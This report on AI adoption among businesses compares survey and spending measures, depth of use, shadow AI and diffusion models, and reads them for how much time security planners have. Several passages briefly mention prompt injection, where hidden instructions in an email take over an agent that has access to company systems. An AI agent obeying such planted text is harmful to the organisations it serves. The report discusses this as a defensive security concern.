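Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs. They argue that senior executives know best what their own firms do. The result is not independent of the Survey of Business Uncertainty, because they worked with the Atlanta Fed, which helps run that survey.

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap between the executives' answers and the BTOS is whom each survey represents. Firms with 250 or more staff provided 27.4% of the answers on AI in the Atlanta Fed's survey and 2.2% of those in the BTOS. The Atlanta Fed also weights its results by employment, so 78% means that about 78% of the labour force works at a firm that uses AI somewhere, not that 78% of firms use it.

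But weighting can't explain the whole gap. The same adjustment raises the BTOS figure only to about 34%, even with rates from October 2026, almost a year after the Atlanta Fed asked its question. Allen's other explanations must therefore account for much of the gap. BTOS respondents may ignore minor uses, because the survey originally asked only about AI in production. About a tenth of them answer that they don't know. Senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

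The 24-point difference between the two Atlanta Fed figures matters for security because it represents workers at firms that use some form of AI but no large language models, the technology behind chatbots and today's agents. A retailer that forecasts demand with older machine learning must maintain its model, but it doesn't have to worry that hidden instructions in an email will take over an AI assistant.

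Use at many of these firms was also light. More than two thirds of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* used AI themselves, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Executives who spend this little time with AI may know that their company has bought it but not know what it can access.

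#### McKinsey and other selected samples

McKinsey's 89% is the share of 1,719 survey respondents who said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one department. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of the world economy. According to Benaich, more than a third of the respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Large companies have many departments, which makes the 89% less surprising, but it is a poor guide to how many ordinary businesses use AI.

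Selected samples can give high figures for small firms too. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,474 owners who had taken part in its 10,000 Small Businesses programme and found that 86% use AI (Scribner, 2026, *How small businesses are really using AI around the country*). The BTOS share for firms with fewer than 50 employees is between 21% and 24%. Both groups are small businesses, so company size can hardly explain the roughly fourfold difference. Owners who apply for a business programme are probably more interested in new tools than most owners, and they may also count uses that BTOS respondents would leave out. Of the owners Goldman Sachs surveyed, 73% spend $100 or less a month on AI.

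#### Workers' answers

Surveys of workers can pick up use that managers don't know about. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025. About 35% had used it in the previous week, but only 12% every day. The polling company Gallup found even lower daily use, at 8%, in mid-2025. Unapproved use also matters for security, since an employee who pastes a contract into a private chatbot account can expose it even if the company doesn't consider itself an AI user. Allen doubts that such use still explains much of the difference between the surveys, but considers it a real problem for organisations.

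### How well businesses predict their own adoption

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. If the answers were accurate, security planners would get half a year's notice of new deployers. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares predictions from 2023 onwards with actual use six months later. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and later close to their expectations.

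In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share of AI users to grow by more than 25% over six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on the paper. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and a little over 21% used it in the second quarter of 2026. The researchers think businesses may have learned to judge their own plans better, but want data over a longer period before concluding this.

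Businesses' predictions of their AI use were, on average, within two percentage points of actual use, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. An error of two points is small compared with a share of 25%, but it can be larger than the change businesses are trying to predict. In early 2024, for example, 5.4% of businesses used AI and about 6.6% expected to do so by the autumn, a rise of about 1.2 points.

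The latest comparison suggests that businesses are again underestimating how much they will use AI. The share using AI in early November 2026 was 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier, which implies a prediction of about 22.7%. The share was 19.5% when they made that prediction, so they expected a rise of 3.2 points. It rose by 5.5, although the change of wording in October may have affected the result slightly. A planner who relied on the prediction would have expected the share to reach 22.7% in November, but it passed that level in August.

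Businesses now predict that 28.2% of them will be using AI by about May 2027. If they underestimate by as much as last time, the share will be about 30.5%. Growth of 0.8 points a month would also bring it to about 30%. These estimates are simple extensions of recent figures, not a fitted adoption curve, and are little guide to any one industry. The accuracy of predictions varied greatly between industries, and businesses in finance and in professional services underestimated the growth in their AI use up to the second quarter of 2026.

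### Choosing a measure for security planning

The choice of measure can move the end of a preparation window by years. Suppose a protection must be ready when half of all businesses use AI. The share of Ramp's customers using AI passed half between December 2025 and September 2026. At its recent rate of growth, the BTOS share would take another two and a half years to reach half.

The BTOS is the best guide to how many US organisations use AI, because it includes those that have bought no AI and its questions cover actual use. For planners, the figure for the relevant size group is usually more useful than the national average. For a large bank or hospital chain, 40.7% is a better starting point than 25%. The employment-weighted surveys are better for estimating how many people work at organisations with some AI, and Allen treats the Atlanta Fed's figure as an upper limit on access to AI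 at work. Ramp's index gives an early signal from businesses that adopt quickly.

None of these adoption rates shows whether the AI is a frontier model or an agent. A company that answers yes in the BTOS may be using voice recognition, a chatbot that drafts advertisements or an agent that issues refunds. The Bureau's AI supplement also records which business functions companies use AI for, but a function such as customer service can involve any of these three kinds of AI.

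In Ramp's data for October, the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of spending. But 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that the two companies get from Ramp's customers, so the 69.5% mostly reflects a few heavy buyers in technology, finance and technical services. The typical customer may be using much cheaper models.

McKinsey does ask about agents. Forty percent of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% in 2025. The share at smaller organisations stayed at about 22%. These rates come from the same selected sample as the 89%, so they are probably too high for businesses in general. The survey also doesn't distinguish agents that can only read documents from those that can also make payments.

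In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian and Stevens (2026) reasoned that agents working around the clock would spread AI use more evenly over the week. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly tokens among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. This is good evidence against widespread unattended operation among these customers, but employees may still be using agents during working hours. An employee who starts five agents on Monday morning and closes them before going home would produce the same weekly pattern.

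## How deeply businesses use AI once they have it

The share of US businesses that use AI hardly changed between December 2025 and early May 2026. In roughly the same months, the heaviest users among OpenAI's enterprise customers pulled far ahead of typical customers. Depth of use can therefore grow at some businesses while overall adoption stays flat, and security exposure rises with depth of use.

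### How far AI spreads inside a business

The US Census Bureau's business survey included extra questions about AI from November 2025 to February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses responded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to study which departments use AI and which tasks workers use it for.

In the study, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, so only about 8% of all firms used it in four or more.

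Firms that used AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). They were least likely to use it in production, distribution and sourcing. Bonney and colleagues also found that workers used generative AI mostly for writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). A chatbot can do all three tasks without access to a company's systems. Many of these firms therefore probably faced only the lighter risks of chatbot use.

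The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI is only a rough guide to its exposure. A firm that drafts text with AI in five departments may be safer than one with a single agent that holds an IT administrator's password. Castellacci (2026) argues in *From the firm- to the application-level* that researchers should count AI applications instead of firms, because one firm can have many that differ widely. In one of the paper's examples, the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors, and applied it to 200,000 pages of internal documents about past software migrations. A survey would count both KPMG and a competitor that gave the same assistant no documents as AI users, but only KPMG's assistant could leak those records.

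### Use that nobody has reviewed

Bonney and colleagues report that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. In some firms, workers use AI although the firm has not formally adopted it. Other firms use AI even though their workers don't. For example, a shop might have software that sets prices with AI while none of its staff use AI.

The five-point difference is therefore roughly the minimum share of firms where workers use AI without formal adoption. Even if workers used AI at every adopting firm, those firms would account for only 18 of the 23 points. The true share must be higher, because at some adopting firms no workers use AI.

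These figures also miss any AI use that the person answering the questionnaire did not know about. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. More of them used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

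Security specialists call this unapproved use "shadow AI". When a company formally adopts a tool, someone can check where the supplier stores data, decide which files the tool may open and add it to the list of software that needs updates. Nobody does this for a tool that an employee starts using without approval. If the supplier later announces a breach, the company may not know it is affected.

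Employees' use of AI is harder for a company to track and control when they use agents. A chatbot on a website receives only what the employee types or uploads, and the company can often see the web traffic. An agent on the employee's laptop has the same permissions as the employee, so it can change or delete any file that the employee can. It may also be a home-made script of a few dozen lines, which an inventory of installed products would miss.

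Canale and Soulis cite one vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 software developers' machines. The vendor found at least one server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data, on 50.8% of the machines. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The rate in other departments is probably much lower, because developers adopt agents earlier than most staff.

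Shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without approval, appeared in 43% of security incidents in IBM's yearly study of data breaches, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is more than twice the previous year's share. More than two thirds of the organisations had no process to limit it. However, all 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach, so the study can't show how much shadow AI raises the risk of one. When so many employees use unapproved tools, some of those tools will appear in incidents they did not cause.

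Official adoption figures can make organisations seem to have more time to prepare than they do, because staff also use AI tools that their employer has not reviewed. A hospital that has bought no AI may still employ doctors who paste patient notes into their own chatbot accounts. *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, a 2026 paper on critical infrastructure, cites Australian evidence that staff routinely share sensitive data with public AI tools. A hospital where this happens has no time left to prepare for such leaks. It may have longer to prepare for AI agents in its patient record system, if staff need the IT department's help to connect them.

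Banning employees from using their own AI tools is unlikely to restore the time available for security work. Canale and Soulis cite a model of company policies on these tools in which a ban left the risk close to its starting level.

### Growth after the purchase

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures how use grows after an organisation buys AI. It studies ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that organisations buy and manage centrally. The data cover organisations that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2026, with weekly counts of messages, active users and output tokens. Weeks without any use are included as zeros. All five researchers have ties to OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

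Total output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted by June 2025, they grew nearly fourfold. About half of the total growth therefore came from organisations that an adoption survey would already have counted as users in June 2025, and the rest came from new adopters.

AI use sped up in early 2026 among old and new customers alike, which suggests that depth of use doesn't depend mainly on the time since purchase. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected customers broadly, perhaps a better model or a new feature. A vendor's update could therefore deepen use at thousands of organisations at once, including some that bought AI only weeks before and have little experience of securing it.

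ChatGPT and other non-agent tools produced most of the growth up to March. More chatbot use does not by itself give AI more access to a company's systems. By June, Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' tokens, so much of the move to agents seems to have happened within a few months. The March and June figures may cover somewhat different customers, which makes the exact timing uncertain.

Larger companies bought ChatGPT Enterprise first. The median US public company that had it employed 2,934 people, compared with 424 at the median public company without it. Some companies without it may use a competitor's product. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise than the rest.

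After adopting the product, however, larger companies used it less per employee. Messages per active user hardly varied with company size, so the difference came from the share of staff who used the product at all. Large companies are therefore likely to have a few heavy users and many non-users, as in the Codex data. The study does not show whether the same is true of private companies.

### The leading tenth of firms

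In *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI defines "frontier firms" as the top 10% of its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user, and "typical firms" as those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. The June ratio ranged from 5.3 in manufacturing to 11.7 in information and technology.

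The gap between heavy and typical use has widened, but OpenAI makes a new ranking each month, so the top tenth in June may include different firms from the top tenth in January. A typical firm in January could have become one of the heaviest users by June, which would have left its security team very little time for security work.

The heaviest users also ask for more in each message. In an earlier edition, OpenAI found that the number of messages explained only 36% of the gap, and that most of the rest came from more complex tasks and longer outputs. This suggests that a company can't judge how deeply its staff use AI by counting logins or messages. That edition defined frontier firms by the 95th percentile, so its ratio of 3.5 isn't comparable with the later figures.

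### Plugins as a measure of exposure

Plugins are the closest public measure of how much access companies give AI. A plugin can combine saved instructions with apps that connect the model to company data and tools. OpenAI gives the example of a sales plugin that contains the team's playbook and lets an agent access the customer database to draft a proposal with current information.

| Users active in a given week | OpenAI staff | Frontier firms | Typical firms |
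|---|---|---|---|
| Used a plugin | 95% | 21% | 9% |
| Used a skill (saved instructions) | not in this data | 19% | 3% |

Users at frontier firms generate 8.3 times as many tokens as users at typical firms, but are only 2.3 times as likely to use a plugin. A typical firm with 1,000 active users would have about 90 people using plugins each week. An attacker who hides instructions in a customer's email may need only one of those people to have an agent that reads the email and has access to something valuable. Typical firms therefore already need some control over plugin connections, even though their staff use AI lightly.

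A breach study gives some evidence that connections create risk. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20% of the breached organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%). IBM does not compare heavy users of AI with light ones, so the study can't show how much risk each new connection adds.

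Plugin use is still an imperfect measure because the weekly figure counts all plugins equally. Some may contain only instructions and give the model no new access, while others may let an agent read a database, change it or send messages from it. The figure also leaves out connections that a company has set up but nobody used that week, which an attacker might still be able to exploit.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 MCP tools for AI agents and estimated their use largely from downloads. Tools that let agents change something, such as a file or a web page, rather than only read it, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or browser. Software development accounts for 90% of the use, so the figures are weak evidence of what agents can do in a hospital or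 a bank.

### What token counts do not show

OpenAI describes tokens as a useful proxy for depth of use but an imperfect measure of business value. They are also an imperfect measure of risk. An agent that writes a 50-page market report from public sources produces many tokens but can do little harm, while an agent that approves a payment may do more harm with only a few dozen.

Counting output tokens also leaves out everything the model reads. An agent that read 10,000 emails and wrote a one-line summary would add very little to the usage measured in these studies. Prompt injection reaches a model through what it reads, so this agent could be more exposed than one that writes more but reads less.

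Some tokens produce no useful work. Amazon employees reportedly ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use (Fortune, 2026). A company that rewards staff for their token counts may therefore appear to use AI more deeply than it does.

Vendor data also have gaps where exposure may be high. Chatterji and colleagues could not see personal accounts, competitors' products or software that companies had built on OpenAI's models. One example of such software is an insurer's public chatbot, which anyone on the internet can try to manipulate. Employees who use AI heavily also do not necessarily have access to secrets. Early-career workers sent eight to nine more messages a week than the average active user at their firm. Executives sent fewer than average, but an executive who uses AI once a month might upload the plans for a merger.

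### Deep use at the largest companies

Researchers can use annual reports to study how deeply companies use AI, without needing a vendor's data. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports that large US companies in the S&P 500 index file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in these filings, which should limit exaggeration.

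The researchers used keywords to find paragraphs about AI, then had the language model GPT-5-mini score each company from 1 to 5. A company gets 1 if the text shows no current use and 2 if it is exploring AI. It gets 3 if AI is part of specific products or processes, 4 if it uses AI in production and expects financial results, and 5 if AI is central to its strategy and embedded across the business. In 2025, 10% of companies scored 4 and 11% scored 5. Together they made up 21% of companies, up from 5% in 2022.

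Technology companies made up about two thirds of those with the top score. Other sectors were much further behind in 2025:

| Sector | No current use (1) | Exploring (2) | Specific products or processes (3) | In production (4) | Deeply integrated (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 0% | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Health care equipment and services | 6% | 11% | 51% | 26% | 6% |
| Banks | 8% | 0% | 85% | 8% | 0% |
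| Insurance | 4% | 26% | 61% | 9% | 0% |
| Utilities | 48% | 13% | 35% | 3% | 0% |

Some of these groups are small. The percentages for banks are consistent with a group of 13, in which 8% would be one bank. Yu and colleagues found that sectors with high scores also had high adoption in the Census Bureau's survey (a correlation of 0.76) and in Ramp's payment data (0.87 in 2025). These correlations support the ranking of sectors more than the score of any one company.

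The scores are a weak guide to how exposed a company is through its use of agents. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has scored 5 every year since 2016, long before today's agents existed. Apple has scored 1 every year, which probably reflects what it writes in its reports more than how its staff work. A bank could also give agents access to its payment system and still score 3 if its report did not mention the expected financial results. The study is better evidence that few large companies outside the technology sector had rebuilt their business around AI by 2025.

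### Why there is no single lag

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how long typical firms will take to reach the level of the leading tenth. Token use at typical firms grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 over the past year, depending on the industry. If it keeps growing by a factor g each year, a typical firm will close the 8.3-fold gap in ln(8.3) / ln(g) years. That is about 2.1 years at the faster rate and 3.3 years at the slower one, so typical firms would reach the leading tenth's June 2026 level between mid-2028 and late 2029.

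They may well get there sooner. Use sped up across all groups of customers in early 2026, and OpenAI has since brought agents to office workers through a product called ChatGPT Work. The estimate also assumes that a given number of tokens reflects the same kind of use in both groups, which may not be true.

Even so, the time left to prepare depends heavily on which businesses a protection is for. Suppose a security problem arises at the level of AI use that the top 10% of OpenAI's enterprise customers had reached in June 2026. Those customers had no time left to prepare by that month, while the median customer may have two or three years. A protection that arrives in 2028 could be in time for the median customer but two years late for the heaviest users. Businesses that have not yet bought AI probably have longer still, unless their employees start using agents without telling their employer.

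## Why organisations adopt slowly, and what speeds them up

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up as organisations copy one another, and slows down again when few non-users remain, so the share of adopters follows an S-shaped curve. Forecasters use such curves to estimate when a technology will reach a given share of organisations, which security planners need to know. The estimate that typical firms will need two or three years to match today's heaviest users assumes instead that the typical firms' AI use multiplies by the same factor every year, which rarely happens.

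### The logistic and Bass models

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic curve:

A(t) = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of organisations that have adopted the technology by time t. C is the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt it. The growth rate r determines how steep the curve is, t₀ is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and e is the constant 2.718 (rounded). Adoption rises at a speed of r × A × (1 − A/C). While A is far below C, the bracketed term is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches C, the term falls towards zero and growth slows to a halt.

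In this formula, organisations adopt only because others already have, so it can't explain the first adopter. The Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969, adds outside influence:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and dF/dt is how fast that share grows. The coefficient p measures outside influence, such as advertising or a vendor's sales calls. The model multiplies q, which measures imitation, by F because organisations have more examples to copy as adoption spreads. The last factor, 1 − F, is the share still to adopt. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with growth rate q. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both models to the spread of home solar panels and found a p consistent with zero, so both described the growth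 equally well.

For past consumer products, p has averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. With these values, a product going from 18% to 25% of the market would gain nearly nine percentage points a year if everyone eventually bought it, or about six if only 60% did. AI use among US businesses rose from 18% to 25% in about a year, so businesses are adopting it at roughly the speed of an ordinary consumer product, at least if light and heavy users are counted alike.

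### A forecast for US businesses

The logistic formula can be rearranged as ln(A / (C − A)) = r(t − t₀), so the left-hand side rises by r every year. The Census Bureau's adoption rate was about 18% at the end of 2025 and 25% a year later. If all businesses eventually adopt AI, C is 100% and the left-hand side rose from −1.52 to −1.10, so r is about 0.42 a year. The left-hand side is zero at 50% adoption, which would take another 1.10 / 0.42, or about 2.6 years, to reach.

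A lower ceiling gives a later date:

| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate r | Time from 25% to 50% | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.42 | 2.6 years | mid-2029 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 2.9 years | late 2029 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 3.8 years | autumn 2030 |
| 45% | 0.63 | never | never |

Two data points can't determine which row is right, because the curve has three unknowns (C, r and t₀). For any ceiling above 25%, some logistic curve passes exactly through both points.

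More data from the early part of the curve would be of limited help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling, because the slowdown has barely begun. The paper gives the example of a technology that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows down. Up to that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so nobody could tell them apart even with perfect measurements.

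Fitted adoption curves also tend to set the ceiling too low. Van Den Bulte and Lilien found in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* that the estimated ceiling is often close to the last level observed. In realistic marketing data, the Bass model can underestimate market size by 20% and overestimate imitation by 30%. A planner who fits such a curve today may expect AI adoption to level off too soon, and so count on more time for security work than there is. Forecasters made this mistake with solar power, according to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Year after year they expected growth to level off, but it continued.

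The Bass model also did badly in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), which used it to predict how many households would install panels in later quarters. Its predictions were off by 47% on average, because adoption was still at an early stage. A model of how individual households weigh the decision was off by 16%. This suggests that, for AI, the reasons organisations wait may be a better guide to adoption than the Bass curve alone.

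The ceiling on adoption may not be constant. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues against modelling adoption as a single logistic curve, because each wave of new capabilities raises the ceiling. For example, a plumbing firm with no use for a chatbot may want an agent that handles its invoices.

Estimates of the growth rate vary just as widely. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.25 a year from McKinsey's adoption surveys for 2017 to 2025, although the logistic curve fits the survey data poorly and the surveys include older kinds of machine learning. It assumes a rate of up to 0.85 for AI agents. If every business eventually adopts, going from 25% to 50% adoption takes 4.4 years at the lower rate and 1.3 years at the higher one.

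### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

In 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors provided about 78% of the power that drove machinery in US factories (Devine, 1983). David and Wright (2003) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that the switch was slow mainly because it was unprofitable to replace old plants that still worked. In a steam-powered factory, heavy shafts and belts carried power from a central engine to the machines. Many owners at first switched to "group drive", in which each electric motor turned a section of the old shafts.

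The later "unit drive" gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so they could be lighter, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of production. A change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. Firms built many such factories in the 1920s, after electricity became cheaper. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

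Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to all inputs, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright credit both electricity and changes in the labour market. Wages rose sharply when mass immigration from Europe ended, and employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers for longer.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like an early electrified factory that used electric motors to drive groups of machines but kept its old layout.

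Measured productivity can even fall at first before rising above its starting level, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Part of the fall may be an accounting effect, since training staff and writing new procedures count as costs although they are really investments. But *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found real losses by comparing US manufacturers' data for 2017 and 2021. Firms that introduced AI had more unfinished goods in stock, bought more robots and shed workers. Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster on average.

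These manufacturers used industrial AI that predated ChatGPT and was harder to try out than a chatbot subscription, so the dip may be smaller for today's tools. But it is likely to return when a company rebuilds its work around agents. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause particular friction in established firms.

### What organisations have to do first

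**Redesign of work.** A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds must decide which refunds the agent may approve, who deals with the exceptions and who answers for mistakes. These decisions involve several departments and often affect the jobs of the people making them, so a better model does not make them less contentious.

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants and found that 22.8% had any AI in 2021. The main barriers were cost, a lack of clear uses and a lack of skills, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). Plants with higher labour productivity in 2019 were less likely to use AI in 2021, so well-run organisations do not necessarily adopt early. Small and medium-sized companies, which employ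 60% of the world's workers, have particular trouble with expertise, computing infrastructure and the cost of integration, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

**Access to data.** A model can't draft a useful contract if it can't read the earlier contracts, or if the reasons behind them exist only in a lawyer's memory. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied companies that build Claude into their own software. It concluded that complex tasks depend on giving the model the right context, and that some firms may first need to modernise their data at considerable cost. Modernising also removes an accidental protection, because records scattered across old systems are hard to search, both for an agent and for an attacker who has taken control of it.

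**Checking of output.** Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, include this cost in a model of when firms adopt AI. A firm gives a task to AI only if

c + v × w ≤ w

where w is the cost of having a person do the task, c is the cost of computing, including failed attempts, and v is the time a person needs to review and correct the result, as a fraction of the time the whole task would take by hand. Suppose a task takes an hour of work at $60 and the computing costs $6. If review takes 50 minutes, AI brings the total to $56 and saves $4. If review takes 55 minutes, the total is $61 and the firm is better off without AI. Free computing would save at most $6 per task, whereas halving a 50-minute review would save $25.

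**Legal review.** Health care AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Privacy law can also stop an organisation from sending records to an AI company. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that company policies also delay or restrict AI use in less regulated sectors.

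**Security review.** Before an agent gets access to a payment system, someone has to decide what it may do there, how to record its actions and how to stop it. Johnston and colleagues say adoption may depend partly on permissions and security requirements, but they do not measure how much delay these cause.

Deep AI use therefore creates security problems, and those problems slow adoption. This complicates the argument for early preparation, because a good protection can leave less time to prepare other protections. Suppose a new permission system cuts a bank's security review of agents from six months to one. The bank's agents then start work in its payment system five months earlier, so any protection that the permission system does not replace must also be ready five months earlier. A serious incident would leave more time for preparation if it made other banks extend their reviews.

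### The case that diffusion has speed limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, a person or firm deciding to use those products, and the products spreading through society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so when models improve suddenly, the way organisations work does not change as suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor intend the argument to hold however fast the methods improve.

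Their strongest evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests do not reveal. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on the doctor's diagnosis.

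Organisations also have much unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to adapt AI to each one separately. Learning through real-world practice can be slow too. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand road tests only as far as safety allowed.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that counts of users exaggerate how far AI has spread. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures are old, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters. Narayanan and Kapoor also called unreliability a major barrier to useful agents and said that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's production code, so they were too cautious about software. Their argument holds up better for hospitals and courts,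 where the law and the risk of harmful mistakes delay adoption.

Critics accept that adoption starts slowly but doubt that it will stay slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes this objection to the essay's argument that AI resembles past technologies because its early effects are gradual. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how very capable systems could speed up adoption by adapting to an organisation, learning on the job and solving the problems that delay their own deployment. Electric motors could not redesign factories around themselves, so if AI can do the equivalent, the history of electrification is a poor guide to how long organisations will take to deploy it.

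### How fast AI is spreading compared with earlier technologies

Appel and colleagues call the speed of AI adoption unprecedented. They report that 40% of US employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farms, and personal computers took about 20 years to spread from early adopters to most US homes. The internet took around five years to reach the adoption rates that AI reached in two.

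Esposito and Zhang call the spread of AI at work "fast but not without precedent". They count from the first usable product. For generative AI, they take this to be GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Technology | First usable product | Earlier share of US workers using it at work | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1977 | 25% in 1984 | 37% in 1989 |
| Internet | 1995 | 16% in 1997 | 42% in 2001 |
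| Generative AI | 2019 | 33% in mid-2024 | 45% in spring 2026 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the starting date. AI adoption looks much faster when counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 than from GPT-2, which hardly anyone used at work. Comparing yearly gains avoids this problem. The share of workers using AI rose by about six percentage points a year between mid-2024 and spring 2026. Over the period in the table, the internet gained 6.5 points a year and the personal computer gained 2.4. By this measure, AI is spreading among workers about as fast as the internet did and more than twice as fast as the personal computer. Firms are adopting AI more slowly than their workers, as they did with electricity and computers.

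### What could make adoption faster

Most offices can use AI without new equipment. Appel and colleagues say AI has spread rapidly partly because it runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Some organisations, however, have older equipment comparable to the old steam plant. In the survey of factories, AI use was correlated with cloud computing and other recent systems, but not with older on-premises computers.

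Agents can also do some of the integration work. Johnston and colleagues found that a large share of Codex use is technical upkeep, such as configuring software environments and managing applications. An agent could write the software that connects a hospital's booking system to its patient records, though the hospital would still have to decide whether to allow the connection.

Vendors can quickly change how people use a product by switching on a new feature. After Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, searches of databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% of use on its website and apps, Appel and colleagues report. Internet research tasks rose from 0.003% to 0.27% after it launched a research mode in April. Both shares were still small, but they had grown many times over within months, and users did not have to buy or install anything. If a vendor adds an agent to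 office software that a company already uses, the company may skip the purchasing process in which it would normally review security.

Departments that start late can catch up quickly because colleagues have already worked out the permissions and the training. OpenAI's legal staff caught up within weeks, though with a lot of help from the company. Companies that start late could also catch up quickly once consultants and software suppliers can sell a standard way of setting up agents.

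### Which delays are likely to shrink

The time spent on checking should fall most as models improve, at least where software can test the result. Automated tests can check an agent's code, for example, but not a legal strategy. The share of Claude conversations in which the user delegated a complete task has already risen, from 27% to 39% in the eight months or so to August 2025. Appel and colleagues could not tell whether better models or growing trust caused the rise.

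The lack of skills should also matter less as agents need fewer instructions, although someone still has to recognise a bad result. Lower prices will probably help less. Appel and colleagues found that the tasks companies used Claude for most tended to be more expensive, and that price had little effect on use. These companies had already adopted AI, so the finding does not contradict the manufacturers who named cost as a barrier. Much of the cost to those manufacturers may come from integration, which agents could make cheaper.

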